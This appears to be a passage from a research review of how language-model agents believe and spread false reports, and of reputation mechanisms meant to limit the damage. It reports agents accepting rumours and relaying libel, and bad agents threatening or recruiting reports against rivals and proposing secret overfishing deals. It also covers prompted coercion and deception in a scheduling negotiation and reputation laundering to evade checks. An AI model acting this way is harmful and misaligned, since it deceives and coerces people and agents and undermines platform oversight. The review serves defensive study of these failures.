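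The remaining four agents had enough information to reach the right majority in 93 of 120 runs without any testimony from the missing witness. When the witness left false testimony behind, they reached it in only 37, close to the result with a liar that stayed to argue. In the last round, honest agents still mentioned the false testimony 273 times, and in 197 of those cases they accepted the location it supported.

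Yan and colleagues also found that the false account passed through longer chains of repetition than the true one. They counted the steps between a statement and the original testimony. Quoting the witness directly is one step, and quoting someone who quoted the witness is two. Among agents whose statements drew on only one of the two accounts, the false account was an average of 2.66 steps from the testimony by the third round, and the true one 1.33. By then, a listener might hear the same claim from several honest agents and mistake it for agreement among independent sources.

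Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen none of the events. When the observers only read the finished discussion, they reached a false majority in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, and a true majority in 32 runs, compared with 31. They were more cautious than the participants but no better at finding the truth. When the observers joined the discussion, false majorities fell by 90%, but true majorities also became rarer.

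General caution of this sort would not make gossip sustain giving, because doubt helps only when listeners apply it more to false reports than to true ones. In the earlier calculation with b = 3, c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent stops giving when 40% of reports are wrong in each direction. Giving becomes worthwhile again if listeners dismiss half of the false accusations and none of the true ones. But if they dismiss half of all accusations, true or false, giving remains a losing choice because refusers escape punishment too often.

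### Rumours in a shared feed

A message can also mislead agents even if every statement in it is true. Hu and colleagues took 1,090 rumours from six events discussed on Twitter. For each rumour, other language-model agents selected true fragments and arranged them into posts that suggested the rumour without stating it as fact. The agent under test read the feed and wrote down its conclusions before Hu and colleagues asked whether the feed supported the rumour.

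Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Proprietary models accepted 74.4% on average, and open-weight models 70.3%. For two thirds of the model-event combinations, in at least half of all runs the agent reported confidence of 0.8 or more in its earlier conclusions and then ended up accepting the rumour.

One of the rumours was that the police in Ferguson, Missouri, were leading a smear campaign against Michael Brown, whom an officer had shot. The posts mentioned that the police had released surveillance footage, that coverage had shifted to Brown's character, and that members of the community alleged bias. All five agents in the published example accepted the rumour, although none of the posts established that the police had coordinated anything. The agents inferred the intent themselves, much as C might decide that B is a thief after reading that B received a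 payment and that a customer is still waiting.

Acceptance of the rumour stayed above 50% even when Hu and colleagues consulted more agents. They tried a majority vote among five agents and, separately, a judge that reviewed the feed along with the five agents' reports. The five agents had all read the same posts, so their agreement was not independent evidence. Reading five confident explanations may even make a judge more likely to believe the rumour than reading the feed alone.

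*Lying with Truths*, a conference version of the same research, reports that reasoning models were more susceptible than ordinary ones. This seems to conflict with ALIGN, where DeepSeek Reasoner and o4-mini were among the most honest and cooperative models. But the tasks differ. Reasoning helps an agent in ALIGN work out what it will lose later by refusing, whereas it can help an agent reading a feed full of gaps invent the missing connections.

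These acceptance rates describe a well-prepared deception. For one event, the full procedure achieved 77.0% acceptance, while a single agent working from one prompt achieved 26.8%. An agent that casually maligns a competitor is closer to the lower figure. Hu and colleagues partly countered the deception with a monitor that checks whether any individual post directly supports the claim. Showing its assessment to the agents raised accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

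### Doubts that disappear along the way

An agent that marks a report as doubtful may still mislead the next agent if the retelling omits that warning. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that models dropped a claim's unverified status in 10% to 13% of summaries and 36% to 90% of memory notes, and that later agents then often treated the claim as settled.

Even if C treats gossip carefully, its successors may believe it. If C notes that "A, a competitor, says B did not deliver; unconfirmed", a later summary may read "B does not deliver". A RepuNet record keeps the warning about A only if the model happens to include it in the verbal description. ALIGN's public log preserves the source, but this doesn't help agents that act on their own condensed notes without consulting the log.

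### Do findings about facts apply to claims about conduct?

Most of this evidence that agents are credulous concerns where an object is or what happened in the news. Some of the findings extend to gossip further than others.

The results on relaying and lost doubts should carry over to gossip almost unchanged. An agent that repeats a claim without its source, or cuts "unconfirmed" when shortening a note, does so whether the claim is about an object or another agent. Yan and colleagues' puzzles are also closer to gossip than they may appear, because a witness who invents a move is reporting an action that never happened.

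The acceptance rates from the puzzles are less transferable to agents that trade for their owners. A seller usually deals with many customers, so honest reports about it accumulate, whereas only two characters saw the turnip's last move. A seller can also defend itself and may have records to show. An agent that trades for its owner loses money if it believes a lie, while the agents in the puzzles lost nothing by voting for the wrong location.

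Calling someone "unreliable" is vaguer than saying where a turnip is, since the word can mean one late delivery or ten thefts. An accuser can therefore retreat to a weaker charge when someone challenges the stronger one. False accusations are also harder to expose than false recommendations. An accusation keeps the listener away from the dealings that would correct it, while a listener who follows a recommendation deals with the seller and learns the truth at its own expense.

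An agent's own experience with a partner can also mislead it. In the hidden-role game Avalon, some players secretly work against the rest, and a player who is loyal in one game may be a traitor in the next. In a series of 188 games, language-model agents relied on reputations from earlier games and later warned against doing so. The warning was sensible because a true record of loyal play may reveal little about how a player behaves when it has a reason to betray. Similarly, a seller's honesty in small deals may reveal little about how it will behave in larger ones.

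On balance, the evidence suggests that agents should cope fairly well with false gossip about a seller that many independent customers have reported on. They will probably do badly when a seller is new, one agent claims to have dealt with it, and others repeat the claim. Nobody has yet tested both situations with the same models and the same lies.

### Libel and warnings among deployed agents

*Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) describes both harmful and useful cases of agents passing on reports. In its eleventh case study, an impersonator induced an agent to send a defamatory claim about a person to its contacts and other agents. In the sixteenth, agents shared warnings with one another.

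In the libel case, the agent trusted the supposed sender of an instruction instead of checking the claim. Confirming the sender's identity would have stopped this attack, but a real owner can also be mistaken or hold a grudge. Before accusing someone in front of many recipients, an agent therefore needs to establish both who is asking and whether the accusation is correct.

Stopping agents from passing on what they hear would also block useful warnings like these. A warning protects other agents only if they act on it before they are harmed, which usually means before they can confirm it from experience. This readiness to act on unconfirmed reports also helps libel spread. A recipient could limit the damage by matching its response to the evidence. An unconfirmed warning might justify a delay or a request for proof of delivery, but a permanent refusal to deal with someone should require stronger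 evidence. These two cases are single incidents, so they cannot show how often agents spread libel or useful warnings.

### Are people better at spotting lies in gossip?

People also believe false gossip. In Peters and Fonseca's trust game, lies about fair trustees lowered investors' earnings, which suggests that the investors did not reliably recognise the lies. However, earnings are an indirect measure of belief and do not show what share of the lies the investors caught.

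People seem more likely to object than agents. In Hua and colleagues' comparison of two forums, people challenged an initial judgement about three times as often as agents did. But people can object to true gossip too, so more objections don't necessarily mean better detection of false gossip. The forums also differed in their topics and customs.

Agents can also use the two cues that Dores Cruz and colleagues examined, independent agreement and conflicts of interest. An agent with a complete log could apply them more thoroughly than a person, who rarely remembers who first told a story. The agents in Yan and colleagues' puzzles could see every statement and were supposed to consider whether sources were independent, yet most of them still sided with the liar. So far no experiment has given people and language-model agents the same false reports and the same ways to check them, so it is unknown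 which are harder to fool.

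## Which rules limit the damage from false reports?

A platform can limit the damage by verifying a report before acting on it and by giving less weight to reporters whose earlier reports failed verification. Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules in simulations of social media, chatbots and fishing. The most dependable rule was to verify reports and penalize a reporter more for each further false one, though it scored best in only four of twelve settings.

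### Verification and its side effects

Under the simplest rule, the platform removes every agent that another agent reports, so a false report works as well as a true one.

The second rule, Checked, fixes this by sending each report to a verifier, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. The verifier is given the platform's rules, the accused agent's actions in the last three rounds and the reporter's stated reason, and returns a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a score of 1 leads to removal. The verifier is not given the accused agent's private reasoning, which a real platform would probably lack too.

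Verification leaves two problems. The platform pays for a call to the verifier for each report, so an agent that files many reports raises the platform's costs. There is also no penalty for a rejected report, so a liar can try again every round until the verifier makes a mistake. If the verifier wrongly confirmed 5% of false charges, and its errors were independent, ten false reports about one agent would have a 40% chance of getting it removed.

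The third rule, Backfire, removes any reporter whose report the verifier rejects. This stops agents from flooding the platform with false charges, but it punishes one honest mistake as severely as repeated lying. It also removes accurate reporters when the verifier errs. If the verifier recognises 80% of real violations, an agent that files three accurate reports has a 49% chance of being removed, while an agent that never reports runs no such risk.

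### Scoring each reporter's reliability

The fourth rule, RepVote, judges reporters by their whole record. If the verifier has found v of an agent's reports valid and f false, the agent's reporter reliability score is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a score of 2/3. When an agent reports another agent, B, the platform adds the reporter's score to a running total for B and calls the verifier once that total reaches 2/3. The platform then updates the scores of everyone who contributed and resets the total, but it never removes an agent for a false report. One report from a newcomer is therefore enough to trigger a check, while reports from an agent with a poor record add little to the total and seldom trigger one.

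An agent can defeat this score by mixing true and false reports, a tactic Ye and Steinhardt call reputation laundering. If a fixed share p of its reports are false, its score settles at 1 − p. An agent that keeps p below one third stays above 2/3, and each of its lies still triggers a check. Even if an agent files two false reports for every true one, its score settles near 1/3, so two of its reports about the same target are enough to trigger one. True reports are easy to collect where violations are common and visible, as in the fishing environment.

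They consider two changes. One multiplies the number of false reports by a penalty factor k, which gives

(2 + v) / (3 + v + kf)

The other also makes the penalty grow, charging k × j for an agent's j-th false report:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

The fifth rule, EscRepVote, uses this escalating version with k = 3. An agent with 2 valid and 2 false reports scores 4/14, because its false reports carry penalties of 3 and 6. With 10 of each, the penalties total 165 and the score is 12/178.

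| | Each false report counts once | Each counts three times | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with 2 valid and 2 false reports | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Score with 10 valid and 10 false reports | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Valid reports needed to offset 1 false one | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Valid reports needed to offset 10 false ones | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An agent with a score of 0.52 needs two reports about the same target to trigger a check on its own, and at 0.07 it needs ten. The factor of three alone would not lower the score this far, because an agent that lies half the time would settle at 0.25 however many lies it told. Under the escalating penalty, its score keeps falling towards zero. An agent that sends 340 reports and wants to keep its score at or above 2/3 can include 113 false ones under the first formula, 48 under the second and only 10 under the third.

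The escalating penalty has a drawback that Ye and Steinhardt's analysis omits because it assumes that the verifier makes no errors. Suppose an honest agent files 100 accurate reports and the verifier wrongly rejects 20 of them. The agent's score would be 0.80 under the first formula, 0.57 under the second, and 0.12 under the third. Any steady rate of rejected reports, however low, eventually silences an honest reporter as well as a liar. Runs of 15 rounds may have been too short for this to matter much.

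### How the five rules performed

To compare the rules, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of rule-breakers and the share of rule-followers that the platform had removed after each round. They plotted the first share against the second, then divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would produce over the same range of removed rule-followers. This ratio, normalised AUC, is 1 for random removal. If a platform removes 40% of rule-breakers and 10% of rule-followers, at a steady ratio throughout the run, it scores 4.

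The table gives the average over eight runs for each combination of environment and bad agents. Bold marks the best rule in each row.

| Environment and bad agents | Remove at once | Verify first | Remove failed reporters | Reliability score | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, trained | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
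| Social media, hint to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Social media, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, trained | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint to misuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
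| Fishing, trained | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, hint to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

Verification alone did better than immediate removal in eleven of the twelve settings and tied in the other. The escalating rule came first or second in eleven settings, and its worst score was 1.77. Every other rule scored 1.25 or less in at least one setting. Platform operators who don't know what kind of liar they face therefore have good reason to choose the escalating rule.

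Removing agents whose reports failed verification worked best in five settings, all with prompts that hinted at or ordered the misuse of reports. Agents with such prompts file false reports, so this rule also removes many of the rule-breakers. Among chatbots with trained bad agents, it scored 0.72, which is worse than chance and worse than removing everyone reported. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to honest reporters' mistakes and the verifier's errors. In the social media setting where agents were told to win, Backfire had removed about as many rule-breakers as the escalating rule by the end, but roughly twice the share of rule-followers.

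The escalating rule did worse than plain verification in two settings where the bad agents' prompt told them to win but didn't mention reports. These agents filed only modestly more false reports than good agents did, so the reporters' records probably added little information. The rule also did worse than the simpler reliability score in fishing with trained bad agents, whose reports were mostly accurate.

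A platform can score high while leaving nearly all its rule-breakers in place. For example, it would score 4 if it removed 4% of rule-breakers and 1% of rule-followers. The averages are also noisy. In social media with trained bad agents, the escalating rule with k = 3 scored 2.76 in the main experiment but 3.40 in a separate test of different penalty factors, which had four runs per setting.

That test covered nine settings and values of k from 1 to 7. A k of 3 did best in six of the settings, and a k of 1 did best in none. Ye and Steinhardt did not test a version that triples every penalty without escalation, so their results do not show how much the escalation contributes.

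The experiments also provide little evidence about deterrence. Agents were not told whether their own reports had passed verification, and a liar had no direct way to learn that its score had fallen. The reliability scores therefore worked mainly by filtering liars' reports.

### What verification costs and what it cannot check

Filtering unreliable reporters can also save computation. The escalating rule used less verifier text than Checked in eight of twelve settings, with totals ranging from 63% to 171% of Checked's. Backfire used less than Checked in nine settings, and the simple reliability score did in five. Where these rules used more text, it was probably because a rule that spares more agents leaves more of them to file reports.

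All four rules after the first depend on the verifier. If A tells a platform that B delivered nothing, a verifier can help only if the platform has delivery records or can obtain them. Ye and Steinhardt's platform recorded every relevant action, so its verifier had an easier task than one judging a private deal. The verifier also reads the accuser's text, so a skilled liar could word a charge to mislead the model. The experiments did not include such attacks.

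For future systems, Ye and Steinhardt suggest first using a verifier that needs little compute, then one that needs more for difficult cases. They also suggest using temporary suspensions, which would reduce the harm from mistakes, and treating reports about direct rivals with more suspicion.

### The beta reputation system

The reliability score is a variant of a method from early online commerce. In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) treat each transaction as evidence about how often a trader will behave well. After r good and s bad ratings, the trader's expected rate of good behaviour is

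(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Seven good ratings and one bad one give a score of 0.8. A newcomer starts at 0.5, compared with 2/3 in Ye and Steinhardt's version. The formula is named after the beta distribution, which describes how uncertain the estimate is. Adding up ratings this way assumes they are independent.

Jøsang and Ismail also discount a rating by the reputation of the agent that gives it. If A has r good and s bad ratings of its own, their formula counts one complaint from A about B as

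2r / (3(s + 2) + 2r)

of a full complaint. With eight good ratings and no bad ones, A's complaint counts as 0.73. With two good and eight bad, it counts as 0.12. A complaint from an agent with no record counts for nothing, whereas in RepVote a newcomer's report is enough to trigger a check.

Ignoring newcomers' reports means ignoring a cheat's first victim if that victim has never traded before. But listening to them lets a liar start afresh each time it registers under a new name, a problem Jøsang and Ismail also point out. Their discount has another weakness for gossip, because a seller that always delivers may have an excellent reputation and still lie about its competitors. Ye and Steinhardt's score avoids this by counting only the agent's reports.

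Jøsang and Ismail describe an early case of reputation laundering, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious shortly before the purchase.

The method also has a forgetting factor, which could make the escalating rule less harsh on honest reporters. Jøsang and Ismail multiply old ratings by this factor, a number between 0 and 1, each time a new rating arrives, so old mistakes gradually stop counting. But this applies to old lies too, so a liar could wait until theirs no longer count.

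### Paying for honest reports without knowing the truth

None of the five rules rewards an accurate report, so a self-interested agent has little reason to file one. Peer prediction offers such a reward even when nobody can check what happened. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, developed it for product reviews and similar ratings. The platform uses one buyer's report to estimate how likely another buyer is to report satisfaction, then pays the first buyer according to how well that estimate predicted the second buyer's report.

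In an example from Miller and colleagues, half of all products are good. Buyers of good products are satisfied 85% of the time and buyers of poor ones 45%. If a buyer is dissatisfied, the product is more likely to be poor, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of being satisfied. If the platform paid buyers only for agreeing with each other, the dissatisfied buyer would do better to report satisfaction.

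Peer prediction removes that temptation. After a report of dissatisfaction, the platform predicts a 54% chance that the next buyer is satisfied. After a report of satisfaction, it predicts 71%. It then pays the buyer who reported the natural logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the next buyer's actual report. If the other buyers are honest, a dissatisfied buyer expects −0.69 from telling the truth and −0.75 from lying, so honesty is the better choice. The platform can add a constant to make the payments positive.

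These payments can be too small to stop a rival from making false reports. In the same example, a satisfied buyer that falsely complains loses only about 0.065 points on average. If B's competitor gains 5 points from discrediting B, the platform would have to multiply all payments by about 77 to cancel that gain. An earlier version by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) keeps such a scheme from running at a loss by charging each buyer's reward to someone other than the buyer whose report the reward depends on.

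Honest reporting is also only one of several equilibria. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which discusses the method for honest grading, notes that uninformative equilibria can give agents payoffs at least as high as honesty does. In the product example, if every buyer always reports satisfaction, each receives −0.34, compared with an average of −0.63 when all are honest. Agents that prefer to praise could easily settle on always reporting satisfaction.

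The method works only if one buyer's experience helps predict another's. *Theorist Toolbox* describes a scheme that failed because each grader's score did not depend on what that grader had observed. Gossip can have a similar problem. Miller and colleagues warn that a seller can break the link between buyers' experiences by deliberately varying its service. If B cheats only A, A's honest complaint poorly predicts what others will say.

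*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a related method. People give their own answers and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If 30% of buyers report that B cheated them when the group had expected 10%, those reports score well even though they are in the minority.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models. It scores one model by how much its answer helps an expert model predict another model's answer. The paper finds this method resistant to deception. However, the method evaluates the models' own answers, so the paper does not show whether similar scoring would keep agents honest about their rivals.

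### Reputation penalties in marketplaces

Several proposals from 2026 address false claims among language-model agents, but they mostly concern what an agent says about itself or its products. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which language-model sellers write their own product listings. Competition led the sellers to invent many of the attributes they added, even when they were instructed to be honest. The platform sees only the rate of customer complaints, some of which are mistaken.

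Their mechanism, CARP, lowers a seller's reputation by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the seller's current reputation between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall severity of the penalty. The allowance τ, about 7.5%, covers the complaints that even an honest seller receives. The factor λ, about 3.6, makes the penalty 4.6 times as severe for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each lie by such a seller produces fewer complaints.

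Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under a beta reputation score and 89% under CARP without the allowance. The penalty alone barely changed how much the sellers lied. They became more honest when the program also followed a fall in reputation with a note telling them to reconsider what might have caused it. When the note stayed in memory, the share of added attributes that were invented fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in two open models and by 17 and 34 points in two closed ones. This suggests that agents may ignore a penalty for false reports unless something draws their attention to its cause.

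CARP relies on third-party reports in the form of complaints. It protects buyers from false listings but doesn't protect sellers from false complaints. Yang and colleagues model mistaken complaints as random noise at a rate of about 5%. If an honest seller has 100 customers and five complain by mistake, three fake complaints from a rival's accounts would push the seller's complaint rate above the rate allowed for mistakes. Because CARP penalizes trusted sellers more heavily, fake complaints would do the most damage to the sellers with the most reputation to lose. Yang and colleagues leave collusion between sellers to future work.

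In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let sellers back their claims with a warrant, a deposit the seller forfeits if a buyer successfully challenges a false claim. An honest sale of a high-quality item earns the seller 4 dollars, while passing off a low-quality item as high-quality earns 6. Forfeiting the 8-dollar deposit turns that gain into a loss of 2. Per item, lying under a warrant earns less on average than honesty if buyers successfully challenge more than a quarter of such sales.

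GPT-4o agents made an average of 45.8 counterfeit sales per run with ratings alone and 14.0 with ratings plus warrants. Each version had only five runs, and the advantage nearly disappeared when Lei and colleagues put sellers under pressure from a price war. Like CARP, the mechanism covers a seller's claims about its own goods. Accusers could post similar deposits and lose them if their charges proved false. That would require a reliable way to establish the truth, which Lei and colleagues' market has because buyers learn an item's true quality after purchase.

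### Reputation in debates

*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) uses reputation to combine the answers of several agents working on the same problem. In an ordinary reputation system, an agent may be able to earn trust with correct answers and then use that trust to push a wrong one. MiniRep therefore adjusts each agent's past reputation by the quality of its current answer and by any signs of manipulation. It also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, because their agreement is weak evidence.

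Zhang and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious. On competition mathematics, MiniRep's average accuracy under attack was 61.95%, compared with 54.37% for the best alternative, a beta reputation score. Most of this 7.6-point lead was not due to the attacks, since MiniRep was already ahead by 7.5 points when every agent was honest. Results on other tasks were mixed. On a programming test with agents that built trust before attacking, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five of eight conditions and tied in two.

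MiniRep rates agents' own answers, not their reports about third parties, but its checks would still be useful for gossip. A platform could examine a surprising accusation even if it came from a trusted reporter, and it could count five accusers that run on the same model as fewer than five independent witnesses. Accusations would be harder to check than mathematics answers, because a verifier can judge an answer from the problem alone, but an accusation usually concerns events that the audience did not see.

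### Messages that carry proof

An audience would not have to rely on reputation if messages contained evidence. *PCM* (Proof-Carrying Messages; Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol for this. A separate service records an agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter. When the agent claims to have done something, it attaches the relevant signed records. The receiver checks them and classes the claim as proven, unproven or failed, and a claim that rests only on the agent's word is never classed as proven.

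Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of which contained lies. It accepted 10 of the lies (1.4%), while an ordinary message protocol accepted all 712. In all ten cases the attached evidence was real but out of date. For example, an agent cited a program's passing test result after somebody had changed the code and the tests had failed. The protocol also rejected two of the 83 honest messages.

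PCM covers only four kinds of claims, all about the sender's own actions: that tests passed, that the sender reached a website, that it wrote a file, or that a person approved an action. An agent cannot use it to prove that another agent cheated. A charge of non-delivery is especially hard to prove, because the sender chooses which records to disclose and the protocol cannot show that something never happened.

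It is easier to see how a similar protocol could help the accused. If it included a new kind of claim for deliveries, B could answer A's charge with a record showing that the dataset had reached A. C would then have evidence beyond the two conflicting accounts. This defence would work only if B learned of the accusation in time and C trusted the service that kept the log. A and B could still disagree about the data's quality, which a delivery record does not show.

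## Can the threat of a damaging report be used to coerce?

A threat to damage an agent's reputation can extract concessions if others are likely to believe the report. There is still little evidence that language-model agents use such threats successfully. In simulations, a few agents have, without being told to, threatened to report their rivals. Agents that were told to use threats often got their way in negotiations, but their refusal to compromise may explain this better than the threats do.

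### Threats, retaliation and warnings

Suppose agent A has bought a dataset from seller B, and C is thinking of buying from B too. If A tells C that B delivered late, to help C choose a better seller, A is giving a warning. If A asks B for an undeserved refund, B refuses, and A then tells C that B is a cheat, A is retaliating. If A tells B to pay the refund or it will tell C that B is a cheat, A is making a coercive threat, a statement that harm will follow unless the target complies. Only the threat offers B a way to prevent the report. A can threaten or retaliate with a true report as well as a false one.

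Some conditional statements are harmless, such as a customer saying that it will post a bad review if its order never arrives. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as an announcement of a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in carrying out. In the paper's example, Alice says she will spend $100 on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. She has no use for the advertisements except as pressure. A customer that would have posted the review anyway is only announcing its plans, and it is asking for something the seller already owes.

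Retaliation can also put pressure on agents other than its target. If A publishes damaging reports about every seller that refuses it a refund, the next seller may pay without being threatened. ALIGN's donors were under a milder form of this pressure, since they knew that recipients would report on them, and it encouraged them to cooperate. The prospect of a report can therefore enforce a rule or extort a payment, depending on what the reporter wants.

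### What makes a threat work

The threat works only if the threatened agent has something to lose. A seller that depends on strangers can lose most of its trade to one accusation, but it loses little if it can easily register under a new name.

Someone who matters to B must also be likely enough to believe the report. They don't have to be certain to believe it, since B may give in to avoid a one-in-three chance of ruin. The agents in Yan and colleagues' puzzles would be a useful audience for an extortionist, because most of them sided with a single lying witness.

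B must also expect A to carry out the threat. Once B has refused, sending the report won't get A a refund and may lead to a penalty. A might still send it to show other sellers that it carries out its threats, or because it was instructed to. Sending a message takes a language-model agent almost no effort, so even a weak reason may be enough.

Finally, B must believe that complying will end the threat. This is hardest to believe when A is a competitor, because A then gains from B's ruin whether or not B complies. B therefore has good reason to believe the threat and to doubt any promise of silence. Anonymous reporting makes the problem worse, because B could not tell whether a later accusation came from A.

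### When reports deter and when they extort

These conditions can be combined in a simple model, devised for this section. Let L be what an agent loses if others shun it, and p the probability that they believe a report about it. The agent's expected loss from a report is then pL. A self-interested agent that expects to be reported only if it refuses a demand will comply if it would lose less than pL by doing so. The prospect of a report also deters misconduct if the agent would gain less than pL from the misconduct.

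Take a loss of 10, a gain from cheating of 4, and a demand of 3.

| How often the audience believes reports | Cost of a true report | Cost of a false report | Is cheating deterred? | Does an honest target pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of all reports | 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 35% of all reports | 3.5 | 3.5 | No | Yes |
| 80% of true ones, 20% of false ones | 8 | 2 | Yes | No |

When the audience believes half of all reports, the reports deter cheating but also let an extortionist collect 3 from an honest seller. If the audience becomes more sceptical of all reports and believes only 35%, cheating becomes profitable again and the extortion still works. If it learns to tell true reports from false ones, sellers no longer gain by cheating or by giving in to this demand.

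General scepticism protects honest agents poorly because the extortionist can lower its demand. If the audience believed only a quarter of all reports, a demand of 3 would fail but a demand of 2 would succeed. Accuracy also gives limited protection. In the last row, an honest seller would still pay 1 to avoid a false report that costs it 2 on average. An agent that can send thousands of messages could earn a lot from small demands. To stop it, a platform would have to ensure that false reports leave the reporter worse off, for example through the penalties that Ye and Steinhardt tested.

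In the model, the threat is also weaker if B doubts that A will carry it out after a refusal or hold back after a payment. If A reports B with probability r after a refusal and s after a payment, paying saves B only (r − s)pL. With p = 0.5, L = 10, r = 0.9 and s = 0.1, paying is worth 4 to B, so B meets a demand of 3. If B instead thinks there is a 40% chance that A will report it even after a payment, paying is worth only 2.5 and B refuses.

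### Threats to reveal real misconduct

Better verification weakens the threat of a false report but strengthens the threat of a true one, so it doesn't protect a cheat from blackmail. Suppose B took A's money and delivered nothing, and would lose 10 if the audience believed A's report of this. If the audience believes 80% of true reports, B will pay up to 8 for A's silence. If it believed all of them, B would pay up to 10.

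Whether this blackmail deters cheating depends on the price of A's silence. If B gains 4 by cheating and pays A 3 to stay silent, B keeps 1 and cheating is still profitable. The threat of a report would have deterred B if A had been unable to sell its silence. A price between 4 and 8 would make cheating unprofitable, but C would still get no warning, and B's record would look clean to its next customer.

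A platform can make silence less valuable by giving the truth other ways to come out. If there is a 70% chance that another customer or an automatic delivery record will expose B anyway, A's silence saves B only 30% of 8, or 2.4, so B refuses a demand of 3. Independent reports therefore weaken blackmail and also help an audience judge whether an accusation is true.

### Threats between competing agents

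Ye and Steinhardt found rare messages in which agents used reports as a threat. These came from the trained bad agents, whose training and prompts did not mention threats. In the social media environment, some agents intimidated competitors directly and others asked third parties to report a competitor. In the fishing environment, some threatened to report competitors as leverage, and others proposed secret agreements to overfish. The chatbots' hostile messages were instead deceptive, such as giving an opponent advice that would make its answer worse.

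These messages show that agents can think of threatening a report without being told to. They are examples, so they do not show how often such threats succeed.

Threats were rare, which is surprising at first because a single report removed its target on the simplest platform. In a group of 16 social media agents, an average agent with ten rounds left stood to lose about 40 votes if removed, so it should have accepted almost any demand that meant losing fewer.

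Agents probably filed reports instead of threatening to because a report removed a competitor with no downside for the reporter, while a threat left the competitor in place and gave it a chance to report first. Threats make more sense when the target is more useful as an accomplice than as a removed competitor, as in a plan to overfish. They would also be more attractive on a platform that checks reports, at least against agents that have broken a rule. In fishing, many agents had violations to hide.

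Recruiting others to report can also help an agent whose own reports are now given little weight. Under a reliability score, an agent discredited for lying would need only one recruit with a clean record to trigger a check.

### Threats in a negotiation over a meeting

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested threatened reports more directly. Two AI assistants negotiated a time for a one-hour meeting between two team leads, neither of whom had authority over the other. Each assistant saw only its own team lead's calendar, which had eight slots. One slot was preferred, some were acceptable because they were free, and the rest were undesirable because they were already booked. Each lead's preferred slot was booked on the other's calendar, but exactly one slot was acceptable to both.

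In the coercion condition, the first assistant's prompt told it to use coercive pressure to get its preferred slot. The assistant could file a review of the other team lead, which went permanently on that person's record, where their managers could see it. It could also report the other assistant for misconduct, which might get that assistant suspended or removed. The target learned of any such report on its next turn. The prompt forbade the first assistant from making things up, offering other slots or arguing about the merits.

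Smith and colleagues gave the first assistant 1 point for its preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and nothing for an undesirable slot or no meeting. In other conditions in the table, they told it to persuade or deceive instead.

| First assistant's instructions | Preferred slot | Acceptable slot | No meeting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 96.8% | 0% | 0.51 |
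| Persuade | 36.3% | 28.7% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 16.9% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 1.8% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Coercive assistants got their preferred slot in more than half of the runs, up from almost none. But most of the other runs ended without a meeting, which was worse for both sides than the compromise, so the average score barely rose. Deception worked much better, so an agent that wants a concession may gain more by lying about its constraints than by threatening the other side's reputation.

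The result depended heavily on which model was the target. Gemma 4 31B accepted the coercive assistant's preferred slot in 79% of runs and GPT-5.4 mini in 73%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 13%. With Claude as the target, 83% of runs ended without a meeting.

Smith and colleagues mistakenly stopped coercion runs after 8 messages, while the other conditions allowed 12. All the coercion runs without a meeting had reached the 8-message limit, so some targets might have given in later. The difference also makes the coercion row hard to compare with the others.

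The threats themselves probably did not secure the preferred slots. The next table shows how much the coercion prompt changed the first assistant's average score for each pair of models.

| First assistant | Against Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Against Gemma 4 31B | Against GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.35 | +0.40 | +0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.32 | +0.43 | +0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.50 | +0.20 | −0.12 |
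| GPT-5.4 | −0.13 | +0.48 | +0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | −0.50 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
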